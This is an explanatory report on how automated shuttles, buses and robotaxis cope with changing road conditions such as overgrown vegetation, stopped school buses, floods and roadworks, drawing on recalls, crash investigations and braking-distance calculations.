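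The best figures come from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, where Beep ran a Navya shuttle on a 2.2-mile campus route in the second half of 2023. In *UNC Charlotte Autonomous Shuttle Pilot Study*, Golchin, Grandhi and colleagues (2024) attribute 24 disengagements to vegetation, 9% of the total and about one for every 34 trips. Traffic signals caused far more. In August the university trimmed branches along the whole route, and vegetation disengagements then fell markedly.

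The paper gives the total number of disengagements as 244, but its categories add up to 267. The 9% matches the larger total; out of 244, the share would be nearly 10%. The breakdown by stretch of road also supports 267. Six of the seven stretches had 166 disengagements between them, and the paper describes the seventh as the worst. A total of 244 would leave the seventh with only 78, fewer than the 82 on one of the other stretches.

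Trimming is the most likely reason for the decline, since trees in Charlotte usually keep their leaves well into autumn. But plants also grow more slowly after August, and there was no untrimmed route for comparison. The paper does not give enough detail to separate these effects.

It is also unclear whether the plants blocked the shuttle's path or kept it from detecting objects. Golchin and colleagues define the category as vegetation that obstructed the shuttle's path, but on the one stretch where vegetation was the main cause of disengagements, they say that thick foliage prevented the shuttle from detecting objects. A blocked path mostly delays passengers, whereas undetected objects could be dangerous. The university did not need to know which problem it had, because trimming helps with both, but anyone using the 24 disengagements to measure safety would need to know.

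### Leaves, snow and roadworks signs

Other seasonal and temporary objects cause similar stops. According to UST's *EasyMile EZ10 autonomous shuttle*, a 2020 profile of a French-built shuttle, falling leaves triggered emergency stops early in the shuttle's development, as did a large butterfly in Australia. By 2020 the company had refined the software, and most emergency stops were for real emergencies.

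Snow can narrow a route much faster than a hedge does. Ploughs often push it to the edge of the road, where it takes up about a metre on each side. The branch in the example would need almost a year to grow that far. The EasyMile shuttle treated the snowbank as an obstacle and stopped. UST reports that in Sweden the company solved the problem by persuading the local council to clear another 50 cm on either side.

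Full-size buses have had similar trouble more recently. BusAndTrainUser's *Autonomous bus trials in Cambridge* (2026) describes a ride in February on an English bus with a specially trained driver at the wheel. The bus braked harshly for roadworks signs that stuck out from the kerb and reacted badly to a hump before a zebra crossing. One enthusiast's account of a few trips cannot show how often such braking happens, but it does show that the problem persisted in 2026 on a bus with cameras as well as other sensors.

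Hedges, snow, roadworks signs and falling leaves can all appear at the edge of a path that was clear when somebody set up the route, but they need different responses. A hedge grows slowly enough for a gardener to trim it on a schedule, while snow needs a plough within hours. A roadworks sign belongs to a contractor who may not know that an automated bus uses the road. A falling leaf lands before anybody can respond, so only better software can help with it.

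### Why designers prefer false stops

An obstacle detector can stop the vehicle for something harmless or miss something dangerous. Pairot, who spoke for EasyMile in UST's profile, considered false stops much safer than missed hazards.

A simple calculation shows how far this preference can go. Let p be the probability that an object is dangerous, M the harm from hitting a dangerous object, and F the harm from a needless stop. Driving on has an expected harm of p × M, and braking has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. Braking is the better choice when

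p > F / (F + M)

If a designer treats a missed obstacle as 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, the vehicle should brake whenever p is above about 0.1%. Of 1,000 objects at that threshold, about 999 would be harmless. The ratio is only an illustration, but it shows why a well-designed shuttle might still brake for a butterfly. Designers could reduce false stops by raising the threshold, but the vehicle would then miss more obstacles. Better recognition reduces false stops without that increase, because it assigns a much lower p to a leaf than to a child.

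False stops do some harm, however. In the Cary survey, riders who had felt unsafe gave 20 substantive explanations, at least eight of which mentioned hard or jerky stops. Another rider had not felt unsafe but complained that the shuttle braked very hard for a tree branch. At a separate event for people with disabilities and their carers, participants asked for an end to hard braking.

Sudden stops also limit how a service can operate. The federal permit for the Cary shuttle banned standing passengers and required an exterior label warning other road users that the vehicle might stop suddenly. The driver on the Cambridge bus warned passengers about harsh braking and did not let them stand. Such a rule has little effect on the capacity of a shuttle with 11 seats, but it would remove much of a city bus's capacity at rush hour.

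Stopping does not always take a vehicle out of danger. In an earlier crash in Las Vegas, a Navya shuttle detected a reversing truck 45 m away and began to slow at 30 m, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2019). It was programmed to stop 3 m from any obstacle. The shuttle had almost stopped when the attendant pressed an emergency stop button, but the two vehicles still collided. The truck driver had assumed that the shuttle would stop a reasonable distance away. The shuttle was right to brake for the truck, but a false stop for a leaf can leave a vehicle just as exposed.

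The main burden on the operator is getting the vehicle moving again. Environmental causes had little measurable effect on the share of time the Charlotte shuttle drove itself, probably because the safety operator could drive past a branch and switch the automation back on. Without anyone on board, each of those 24 disengagements would have needed a remote assistant or a field crew.

### Do robotaxis have the same problem?

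The shuttle findings on branches probably apply only weakly to robotaxis. The Cary shuttle detected obstacles with lidar alone and used its cameras only for supervision, so its software could have trouble distinguishing a leafy twig from a metal rod of similar size. A robotaxi that combines lidar with cameras and radar has a better chance of telling them apart. It can also move over within its lane to avoid a branch, whereas the Charlotte shuttle's operator had to steer round obstacles manually.

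Software that can recognise a twig and ignore it can also wrongly ignore something solid, as Waymo's did with the pole in Phoenix. The recall that followed made the software more cautious again.

Errors in position should also be less common on most city streets, where more of the mapped points come from walls and kerbs than from hedges. But the shuttle trials may understate the problem of people hidden by vegetation. Better recognition cannot identify a child whom no sensor can see, and a robotaxi at 30 mph has less time to react than a shuttle at 12 mph.

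The recent public record on robotaxis includes accidents with trees, but they involved falling wood rather than gradual growth. In February 2026 a branch broke off and fell on the bonnet and windscreen of a Waymo car travelling at 28 mph in Culver City, California, according to a crash report to NHTSA (2026). In the same month a tree fell as another Waymo car was slowing for a queue in San Francisco, according to a second report to NHTSA. Neither report mentions injuries. A newer map would not have prevented either accident, because the branch and the tree fell suddenly.

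Other robotaxi problems have no known link to plants. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* reports that Waymo cars repeatedly got stuck turning right at one junction in March 2026, for unknown reasons. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo's November 2026 recall concerned closed freeway lanes and junctions under manual control.

Vegetation drift could still occur on robotaxi routes. Crash reports would not cover a car that paused beside a hedge and continued after a remote assistant replied. The Charlotte figures exist because Beep recorded each takeover and its cause. For comparable figures on unstaffed cars, a robotaxi company would have to publish its requests for remote help by cause.

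## Which traffic situations do automated vehicles still misjudge?

Traffic does not stay as it was when a route was mapped. The right move on a street often depends on what other people intend, or on a rule that applies for only half a minute. In Texas, according to FOX 7 Austin's *TxDOT urges drivers to reduce speeds, eliminate distractions near campuses*, drivers in both directions on an undivided road must stop when a school bus switches on its flashing red lights or extends its stop arm. They must wait until the bus moves off, the lights go out or the bus driver signals that it is safe to go. Drivers on the far side of a median may continue. A map can show the median and could even list bus stops with their scheduled times, but it cannot show whether a bus has its stop arm out at that moment.

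An automated vehicle may fail because it does not see something. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo, as reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. A vehicle may also misread what it sees, for example by mistaking a loading school bus for a parked one. Or it may read the scene correctly but respond badly, for example by braking hard with a tram close behind.

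A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, so the assistant can correct the vehicle's misreading of a scene but cannot see a child hidden behind an SUV.

### School buses in Austin

During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault came from a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

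On this account, the cars saw the bus but misread the situation. Phil Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, disputes this. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he notes that in many of the videos the car does not visibly stop or even slow down, so a fault in setting off again cannot explain them. The account also poorly fits the Atlanta incident that first drew federal attention. According to NHTSA, the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, turned left around it and passed the stop arm on the other side. Waymo also refers in its filing to "increased rates" of such events, which implies that some had happened before the August release. The fault named in the recall probably explains only part of the problem.

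Published totals of illegal school bus passes in Austin range from 12 to 25, mostly because they come from different dates. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all of its 519 buses, and its police decide which passes were illegal. The table uses the district's running total.

| Date | Total | Latest cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | Five of them after 5 November |
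| 10 December 2025 | 20 | One more, date unclear |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | 11, 13 and 19 December, 12 January |
| March 2026 | 25 | Probably 14 January |
| 25 March 2026 | At least 26 | 25 March |

The figure of 19 comes from Austin ISD's 2025 letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives a total of 24 and the dates of the latest four, which leaves 20 before 11 December. School Transportation News later counted 25. The last row adds a case from Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*, so 26 is a sum, not a figure the district has published.

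Waymo's figure of 12 covers only citations that it linked to this fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. In November 2026, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, repeated a year-old total of 19 for Austin.

The recall dates cause similar confusion. Waymo decided on 30 October 2025 to send out a software fix and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall it filed on 10 December covered that same fix and added no new software. Koopman counts the update and the recall as two failed repairs, although they were the same repair.

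Violations continued after the fix, but at a lower rate. Some of the five after 5 November may have involved cars that had not yet received it, but those in December and later cannot have. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses of different makes for a four-hour test, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and more violations followed. The district put the rate before 20 November at 1.5 a week, while the table adds at most seven cases over the next 18 weeks, or about 0.4 a week. School holidays account for some of the fall.

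### What federal investigators have found

NHTSA opened its first evaluation on 17 October 2025, based on one media report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). On 24 November, the head of its defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the school district wanted, and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed the recall 16 days later but kept driving during those times.

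On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced the evaluation with a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. NHTSA found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the new software. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

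Austin's public list shows the opposite pattern, with at least 19 cases up to 20 November and no more than seven afterwards. Unless NHTSA left out most of the Austin cases, it must know of many incidents that are not on that list. These could come from Waymo's own records or from other cities. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations, but Austin had none either until the Atlanta incident prompted it to review its footage. Austin's bus drivers had not reported any, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

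The fix may still have made a difference even though most of the cases came after it, because the period after it was probably much longer than the period before and Waymo's fleet was growing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo, responding to the query, said it had received no citations since March 2026. A citation needs a camera and a police decision, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations. In early December 2026 the query was still open, and no collision had come to light in any of the school-bus cases.

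On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road in Austin. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Four human drivers had passed the bus while the Waymo was stopped, and a fifth followed the Waymo past it.

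In this case the vehicle correctly stopped at first, but the steward then gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined why the steward gave that answer. But the design let a single word from one person override a correct stop, when waiting would have delayed the empty car by perhaps half a minute. Even a small chance of danger was a good reason to stay stopped, as it is for a shuttle that brakes for a leaf.

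CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, so the NTSB's findings should appear in early 2027.

### The bus that stopped too fast

Waiting can be unsafe, as a crash in Sweden showed. On 25 May 2026 a self-driving bus in central Gothenburg carried passengers for the first time, after about two months of running without them. A driver was on board to take control if necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Self-driving bus in Sweden crashes with tram on first day*. About an hour after the first departure, a tram ran into the back of the bus.

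The Machine Record summarises the internal investigation into the collision by the bus operator, Vy, which the Swedish transport agency released on 26 November. An amphibious tour bus was coming the other way, and the safety operator pressed the brake lightly. As the tour bus passed close to the centre line, the automated system braked hard and brought the bus from 27 km/h to a standstill in 2.84 seconds. A tram travelling about 12 m behind at 28 km/h hit the bus at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously hurt, though some passengers went to hospital for a check.

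A rough calculation shows how little room the tram driver had. At 27 km/h the bus was moving at 7.5 m/s, so with steady braking it travelled another

7.5 × 2.84 / 2 = 10.7 m

before it stopped. The tram therefore had 12 + 10.7 = 22.7 m in which to stop. Its speed was 7.8 m/s, and if the driver took 1.5 seconds to react, the tram covered 11.7 m before it began to brake. To stop in the remaining 11 m, it would have had to slow at 7.8² / (2 × 11), or about 2.8 m/s². That is slightly harder than the bus had braked, on steel wheels that grip less well than tyres. A tram cannot swerve either. At a gentler 1.2 m/s², it would have needed a gap of about 26 m instead of 12.

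Vy concluded that the tram had probably not kept enough distance, but that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. Vy ran the bus, so it could be expected to blame the tram first, but the arithmetic partly supports its conclusion. The tram was following too closely for an emergency stop, though its driver had little reason to expect one because the tour bus was only passing close to the line.

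A tram 12 m behind also raises the braking threshold F / (F + M), because it makes a needless stop (F) much more harmful relative to hitting something dangerous (M). When F was a thousandth of M, the threshold was about 0.1%. If F rises to a tenth of M, it becomes 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. A system that ignores what is behind it will brake too readily where braking is dangerous. It is unclear whether the Gothenburg bus took the tram into account.

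The transport agency withdrew the Gothenburg bus's permit, Ålandstidningen's *Självkörande buss krockade* (2026) reported on 3 July. An investigator at the agency said the crash was not the only reason, according to Omni's *Självkörande buss i Göteborg får tillståndet indraget efter krock*. Västtrafik, the regional transport company, then gave up the city-centre trial. Its project leader concluded that traffic there was too complex for current technology, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss*. That conclusion is fair for this bus but too broad for the technology as a whole, since robotaxis already carry passengers through the centre of San Francisco.

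### Who goes first?

Human drivers settle many situations without a rule. When two cars meet at a gap wide enough for only one, one driver slows down, flashes their headlights or edges forward, and the other responds. These signals have no fixed meaning. A flash can mean "go ahead" or "I'm coming through", depending on the car's speed and sometimes on the country.

Deciding who goes first is difficult for a system that predicts first and plans afterwards, because what the other driver does next depends on what the vehicle does now. If a shuttle edges forward, the oncoming driver will probably wait. If it holds back because it predicts that the driver will go, the driver will go and the prediction will be correct. A vehicle that moves only when others are almost certain to yield may wait a long time.

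Other road users also learn that the vehicle always gives way. Norwegian researchers who filmed slow automated shuttles in Oslo traffic saw people overtake them and sometimes go first when the shuttle had priority. At walking or cycling pace, this mostly delays the shuttle, but it becomes risky when an overtaking car cuts in and the shuttle brakes hard, as the Gothenburg bus did for an oncoming car. People may treat a robotaxi at normal city speed differently, because it is harder to overtake and they have less time to judge whether it will stop.

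### When the usual fallback is wrong

Pulling over is normally safer than stopping in the lane, but it was more dangerous in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, for which the standard response was to pull out of traffic. The car drove about 20 feet towards the kerb with the woman trapped underneath.

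Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because regulators believed the company had held back the part of the video that showed its car dragging a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The car first misread the situation, then made the outcome much worse by moving as its fallback. A driver who had just hit someone would probably have stayed put and got out to look, but the car had no way to detect what was underneath it. Since then it has been easy to argue that an automated vehicle should stay where it is after any impact it cannot interpret, and in this case the car should have done so.

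Staying stopped can be the wrong choice for an automated vehicle at an emergency scene. City officials in Austin reported that at least five driverless cars partly blocked ambulances on their way to a mass shooting around West Sixth Street in March 2026, according to Expansión's *Debut y choque* (2026), which identifies the cars as Waymo robotaxis. Blocking an ambulance can lead to a death. A human driver would usually mount the kerb or reverse out of the street to clear the way, but an automated vehicle's rules normally forbid this.

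Waymo had built its cars to make way for priority vehicles such as ambulances, but after a change to the prediction software, the same feature caused them to drive past school buses' stop arms. Weakening the feature would help at bus stops but could make the cars worse at making way for ambulances, so they have to distinguish between the two.

Police hand signals are also difficult for automated vehicles because they override the traffic lights and the map. The software has to distinguish an officer from a bystander and work out which car the signal is for. The Texas Tribune (2026) lists ignoring police officers and blocking traffic among the problems in Austin. Waymo's November 2026 recall also covered junctions under manual control, so the weakness was not limited to Austin. When the traffic lights went dark in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, many cars needed help with the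 same kind of decision at once.

Official counts are better for roadworks. NHTSA describes one of Waymo's 2026 recalls as involving cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Motor1 reports 3,871 recalled vehicles and at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo took its cars off the freeways while it worked on software to detect such zones, but the November recall again concerned closed freeway lanes. An outdated map could play a part, but cones and signs show that the usual lanes no longer apply, so a car that drives on at speed has either missed them or given the map too much weight.

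### Do human drivers do any better?

Defenders of driverless cars point out that human drivers often pass school buses illegally too. On East Oltorf Street, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. Austin ISD saw 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year before it put cameras on its buses in 2024, and it still sees a little over 7,000. Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of the current total. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told CBS News that the company was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers.

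Critics divide the number of illegal school bus passes by the number of vehicles. School Transportation News assumed just over 100 Waymo cars in Austin and 2.1 million ordinary vehicles, and calculated that a Waymo was 65 times as likely to pass a bus illegally. Koopman assumed 200 Waymo cars and far fewer ordinary vehicles, and calculated a rate of 12% for Waymo cars and about 1% for human drivers.

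Neither side has the figure it needs, the number of illegal passes per stopped bus encountered. A robotaxi works all day, while most private cars are parked most of the day. If a robotaxi meets ten times as many stopped buses as a private car, the ratio of 65 falls to 6.5 and Koopman's ratio of 12 falls to 1.2. Peña mentioned thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country but did not say how many of them involved violations. The claims that Waymo does better than people and that it does many times worse are therefore both untested.

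Another argument in defence of automated vehicles, that a software fix can reach a whole fleet, is fairly well supported. Waymo's first known case of the fault was on 22 September 2025, and eight weeks later every affected car had the fix. The weekly rate of violations in Austin then fell by roughly three-quarters. The bus cameras, with fines for human drivers, took longer and reduced illegal passes by between 30% and 40%.

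But the fault had spread in the same way. One software release in September gave it to the entire driverless fleet, and no bad habit among human drivers could spread like that. The repair was also incomplete. The district's police found that about 98% of drivers who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo's cars kept receiving tickets. The comparison is a little harsh because it treats a whole fleet as one driver, but cars that share software also share its mistakes. In one case, the remaining weakness was a person's answer, which the November fix did not address.

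Koopman proposes excluding stopped school buses from the operating limits until Waymo has shown that its cars can deal with them, or using safety drivers near them in the meantime. He thinks a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful human driver in each particular situation, a strict test that a fleet could fail even if it hurt fewer people overall. Waymo accepted a similar limit for roadworks when it withdrew from the freeways. But in Austin it refused the district's request to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, more than eight hours a day that include both rush hours.

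A narrower limit would be much less disruptive. Koopman suggests that the cars could treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show. They would lose a little time at each bus, and occasionally a car would wait behind one that was parked. The car would then need correct guidance from a remote assistant.

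## Why does higher speed make the unexpected harder to handle?

Waiting behind a stopped school bus works because the car can stop in time and is fairly safe where it stands. On a fast road, the car may not be able to stop in time, because stopping distance grows almost with the square of speed while the range of its sensors stays the same. A stopped car is also a hazard to the traffic behind it.

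### How much road a stop takes

A vehicle covers some distance before its brakes take hold and more while they slow it. If its speed is v and the delay is t, the first distance is vt. Braking at a steady rate a then takes v/a seconds, at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A vehicle moving at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) that brakes at 3 m/s² after a 0.5-second delay travels 8.9 m during the delay and 53.3 m while braking, or about 62 m in total. The delay allows for recognizing the hazard, planning and building up brake pressure. The braking is firm but bearable, slightly harder than that of the bus in Gothenburg. The last two columns of the table are based on assumed emergency braking rates of 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one, which are plausible round figures for a car with good tyres.

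| Speed | Firm braking | Emergency, dry | Emergency, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | 7.5 m | 5 m | 6 m |
| 40 mph | 62 m | 32 m | 49 m |
| 65 mph | 155 m | 75 m | 120 m |

When speed rises about fivefold, from 12 to 65 mph, the distance needed for a firm stop becomes about 21 times as long. A wet road does not change that distance, because the tyres can still manage 3 m/s², but it removes most of the reserve for braking harder. On a dry road, a car at 65 mph that notices a hazard 100 m away can brake harder and stop with room to spare, but on a wet road it cannot.

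Braking late is also more dangerous at higher speeds. If a car at 65 mph begins a firm stop 100 m from an obstacle, about two-thirds of the distance it needs, it hits the obstacle at 41 mph. A shuttle at 12 mph with the same fraction of the distance it needs hits at 9 mph.

### How far ahead can the sensors recognize a hazard?

There are few good public figures for how far away a tyre or a sheet of water can be recognized. Lidar makers usually quote the range at which a large panel produces its first returns, but software needs more than a first return to recognize an object. Simple geometry shows why small, dark and flat hazards are difficult to recognize.

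If a 128-line lidar on the roof spreads its lines evenly over 40 degrees, neighbouring lines are about 4 cm apart at 7.5 m, 34 cm apart at 62 m and 85 cm apart at 155 m. A strip of tyre tread 15 cm high would catch three or four lines at the shuttle's stopping distance of 7.5 m, but could lie between two lines at the longer distances. A real system does better because long-range lidars pack their lines more tightly near the horizon and the vehicle's motion shifts the lines between scans, but it still has few points to work with.

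Dark objects return less light. For a large surface the returning light falls with the square of the distance, so the maximum range varies with the square root of the share of light that the surface reflects. A lidar that just detects a pale car reflecting 80% at 240 m would detect a black tyre reflecting 5% at

240 × √(5/80) = 60 m

That is slightly too late for a firm stop from 40 mph and much too late from 65 mph, even with emergency braking. Cameras can help by day, but at night they depend on headlights, which light a dark object poorly at that range.

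Water is harder to detect because it is flat. From a sensor 2 m above the road, a flooded stretch 10 m long that begins 62 m away fills only about a quarter of a degree of the vertical view, less than the gap between two lidar lines in the example. When it begins 7.5 m away, it fills more than eight degrees. Still water also reflects most of the laser light away from the sensor.

Rain increases a vehicle's stopping distance and reduces how far ahead it can detect hazards. Waymo (2022) explains that wet roads create reflections that cameras pick up, that fog, mist and rain alter sensor data, and that droplets, dirt and ice foul the sensors. Radar is less affected by rain, but it is poor at detecting flat water.

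An operator can turn the formula round and ask how fast a vehicle may go if it can rely on seeing a hazard only at distance s:

v = √(a²t² + 2as) − at

With firm braking and the same delay, a vehicle can stop within 50 m of reliable sight from about 35 mph, and within 30 m from about 27 mph. Human drivers often go too fast on dark roads to stop within the distance they can see, and they usually avoid a crash because the lane ahead is usually clear. A fleet that drives millions of miles will sometimes find the lane blocked.

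### The flood that the software detected

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This happened in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026). The water swept the car off the road, and Waymo's crew needed most of a day to retrieve it from the trails along Salado Creek, Government Technology reported.

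Waymo had some warning of the problem. Another empty car had got stuck in San Antonio floodwater earlier that April, according to KEDT's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Government Technology also reports that Waymo cars carrying passengers got stuck in Phoenix floods, including in a September storm. Nobody was hurt in these cases.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 24 April to recall 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems, every one that Waymo used for driverless operation. The defect described in the filing is limited to higher-speed roads, where a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross.

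So the sensors worked, and the failure was in the software's response. Slowing down was a reasonable first step, since a car gets a better view as it approaches and needs less room to stop. But until the software has established that the water is shallow, it should keep the car slow enough to stop before the water's edge. That should have been possible here unless the car detected the water very late. Slowing from 40 to 20 mph takes three-quarters of the braking distance needed to stop from 40 mph, and a firm stop from 20 mph takes only another 13 m. The filing doesn't include the reason the car continued, its speed at the water or the distance at which it detected the flood.

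Depth is the difficult part of the decision, because 10 cm of muddy water and a metre of it look much the same from above. Around 30 cm of fast-moving water can carry off a small car. A stored map could help the software estimate the depth. If the software finds the waterline at the edge of the flood and the map shows the road dipping 60 cm below that level, the water is about 60 cm deep, provided the road has not washed away.

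Stopping for all water would also cause problems. In early May a Waymo car stalled at water on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin while human drivers in the next lane drove through without difficulty, according to Traffic Technology Today. This was a false stop, like those shuttles make for leaves, but on a much busier road. It was still far less serious than losing a car in a creek.

### An interim remedy, then more water

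On the day of the flood, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that restricted where and when its whole fleet could drive. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars out of conditions with a raised risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. The software could still make the same faulty decision, so the protection depended on a person or system predicting a flood before a car reached it.

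In its acknowledgement letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Nine days later, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio. TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Pauses Atlanta Service As Its Robotaxis Keep Driving Into Floods*, concluded that the new precautions had apparently not been enough. Waymo cited the amount of rain. The precautions also concerned faster roads, so they may not have covered that junction.

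Over the summer, Waymo audited places that might flood, made its weather alerts react faster, and updated the cars' software to detect floodwater better and change their routes, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). These changes are probably the final remedy that the recall had left open, or a large part of it. Passenger service returned to San Antonio in September, and KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that it opened to everyone in October. By then, Waymo said it had fixed the flooding issues, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

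On 18 November, 58.7 mm of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that, according to the city's mayor, at least five Waymo cars stopped in flooded streets. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and Waymo's staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move it remotely to the right-hand lane. Waymo had already reduced the number of cars on the road that morning. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that the company suspended the service at about 11 a.m. By then, one car was blocking traffic at a flooded junction and another was disabled in water on Bayshore Boulevard.

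These cases do not establish that the San Antonio fault had returned, because they happened on city streets and it is unclear from the reports whether each car drove into deep water or stopped as the water rose around it. Stopping in a flood keeps a car from driving further in, but leaves it stuck in a street that ambulances may need. The update evidently did not keep cars out of such places.

Five days later, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, Waymo suspended Bay Area rides before the rain arrived, following several days of talks with the city about the forecast (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Suspending service in advance works well for a forecast storm but helps less with a blocked drain or a burst water main.

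### What a safe fallback needs on a fast road

When a shuttle at walking pace stops in its lane, the traffic behind it can usually stop too. A driver approaching at 25 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 26 m to stop on a dry road. At 65 mph, the same driver needs 104 m, or about 150 m on a wet road. Suppose a lorry ahead of that driver changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle only 70 m away. The driver will hit it at about 49 mph, even on a dry road.

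To reach a minimal risk condition on a motorway, a vehicle has to stop outside the live lanes whenever possible. Slowing gently from 65 mph, at 1.5 m/s², takes 19 seconds and 280 m, not counting any lane changes. The vehicle has to keep steering, braking and watching the traffic behind it throughout, even if it is stopping because of a fault in one of those systems. A high-speed driverless vehicle therefore needs duplicate brakes, steering, power and computers, and sensors that overlap enough for it to change lanes after losing one.

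The vehicle also needs somewhere to stop. Some bridges and roadworks leave no usable shoulder, so it may have to continue slowly to the next exit. Once it has stopped, it has to warn approaching drivers and stay visible until a field crew arrives.

Remote assistance cannot replace any of this. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, says in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delay becomes a serious problem for remote help at 70 mph. The assistant's response time adds more delay than the network does. If an assistant needs five seconds to look at the scene and answer, a car at 70 mph travels 156 m in the meantime. The system has to drive without help during those seconds, and an assistant can help mainly after the car has slowed or stopped.

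### Robotaxis leave the freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025 and has twice withdrawn from them, both times because of roadworks. The first withdrawal followed the 13 construction-zone incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area. The Phoenix cars, on 11 and 19 April 2026, failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. The Bay Area cars, all on 18 May, drove between the cones that separated an open lane from a closed one. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), again Waymo's own filing, the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

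The second cause is closely related to speed. The filing does not name the other hazards, but on a freeway, braking hard or driving slowly almost always creates one. Software that weighs surrounding traffic heavily may therefore rate an empty, coned-off lane as the safest place, even though the lane is empty because people on foot may be working further along it.

In at least some of these cases, the problem was probably how the software interpreted the cones. Sensor range explains the cases poorly, because cones are designed to be seen. To close a 12-foot lane at 65 mph, the US manual on signs and roadworks calls for a tapered row of cones about 780 feet (238 m) long. That is longer than the distance a car needs for a firm stop at that speed, and driving past it takes about eight seconds.

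Waymo paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). New software helped its cars identify construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo also let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Every driverless car had the software by 29 June. Freeway driving had restarted on 25 June, and Bay Area passengers were due to get freeway rides back around the beginning of August, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

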